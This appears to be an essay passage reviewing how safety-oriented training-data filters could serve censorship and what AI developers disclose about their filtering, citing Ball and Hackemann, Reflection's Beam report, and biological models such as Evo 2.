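In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that methods for making models safe can serve anyone who controls them. A filter that removes text on weapons could just as easily remove text on a massacre or an opposition party. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

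Their main evidence about training filters comes from China. Rules from August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid harming the nation's image. According to a 2024 *Financial Times* report that they cite, Chinese companies begin by filtering out problematic information and building a list of sensitive keywords. A label for text that harms a nation's image would be too broad even if a classifier applied it perfectly, because the definition could include any critical history.

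Ball and Hackemann also describe an indirect effect. Western models tend to give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because much of the available text in it has already passed through censorship. Ordinary filters can have a similar effect. A developer who trains on C4 gets the gaps left by its blocklist, even if they would never have chosen that list.

One reply is that governments have easier ways to censor AI. They can ban a model, as China has done with Western ones, or order a company to change the model's instructions. Ball and Hackemann agree that training filters are the hardest of these methods to misuse, since they require a lot of computing power, expertise and access to the training process. As an example of an easier method, they describe a Chinese chatbot that wrote an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a refusal.

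Training filters have two advantages for a censor, though. A user who gets a refusal can tell that there is something to hide, whereas a model trained without any text about an event may just appear to lack the information. The gap also remains after the developer publishes the weights, when people can often train a refusal away but can't recover the missing history unless they supply it themselves. This durability makes filtering attractive for weapons knowledge, and it would be equally useful for suppressing political history.

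Another reply is that courts and laws protect people in democracies. Ball and Hackemann answer that many countries have no comparable laws, and that in the United States the First Amendment might even protect a private company that manipulated its own model. They want alignment research to continue, because unsafe models also cause serious harm. They call for independent audits, tests that detect suppressed information, and enough competing models for users to have a choice.

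Their argument is convincing as a warning but gives little help in setting a threshold. It does show why making a label more precise isn't enough. Better classifiers would also help a censor, because a filter that removed only the forbidden viewpoint would have fewer side effects for anyone to notice. When a label is over-inclusive, outsiders may be unable to tell whether text was removed by mistake or deliberately suppressed. In both cases, outsiders need to know what the developer meant to remove and what the filter actually removed.

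### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers use basic data filtering for safety. Few details are public. O'Brien and colleagues looked at 2025 statements by developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and found that none precisely described what and how much the company had filtered, what method it had used, or how it had tested the result.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, is uneven in what it discloses. It describes quality filtering in unusual detail. Of the 47 trillion tokens of English web text left after removing duplicates, hand-written rules removed 68%, and a quality classifier then removed 55% of the remainder. The team also tested a commonly used set of rules and found that they would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its final mathematics, science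 and code collections from the web. This is a good example of a developer checking whether a standard filter is over-inclusive and changing it. However, the report breaks down the results by subject, so readers can't tell whether some dialects or regions lost more text than others.

Reflection describes its safety filter in one paragraph, with far less detail than it gives on removing dull web pages. It removed sexual content and some personal data, and plans to add separate detection for individual harms. The paragraph doesn't give the share of text removed or the filter's precision.

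Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, omits the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, omits a large set of viral proteins. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so outsiders can't work out what the exclusion achieved or what useful abilities it removed.

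### What an outsider would need

An outsider needs information about each kind of cost to judge a label. The table compares what O'Brien and colleagues published about their research filter with what Reflection published about its safety filter.

| Information | O'Brien and colleagues | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Based on WMDP-Bio, with prompts and sample terms | Broad categories |
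| Share removed | Given for each filter and phase | Not given |
| Precision | Blocklist only, on test sets | Not given |
| Near-domain scores | School and college biology, with an unfiltered model for comparison | Molecular biology 48.5%, with no unfiltered model |
| Removal by group | Not given | Not given |
| Refusal tests | None on the filter's effect, since the models had no chat training | Refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones |

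Reflection's results can help someone decide whether to use the model, but they can't show what the filter did. The biology score is well above 33%, the test makers' reference score for human experts, but an unfiltered version might have scored the same or higher. The refusal rates combine the effects of the filter with those of extensive safety training. To isolate the filter's effects, an outsider would need results from the same tests on a filtered and an unfiltered model.

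Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this. A list of every document that a weapons filter removed would show attackers what to read, and O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private as a precaution. A full blocklist could also help someone write harmful text that avoids it. These reasons don't apply to the share removed, the precision or the test scores, which contain no information about how to make a weapon. A developer could give independent auditors access to the removed documents under a confidentiality agreement. Ball and Hackemann propose such access for alignment data in general and note that the EU's AI Act already requires developers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities.

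Auditors would also need the number of documents in each score band and a random sample from each. They could then estimate how many benign documents the developer gave up for each hazardous one at the chosen threshold, and ask the developer to defend that number.
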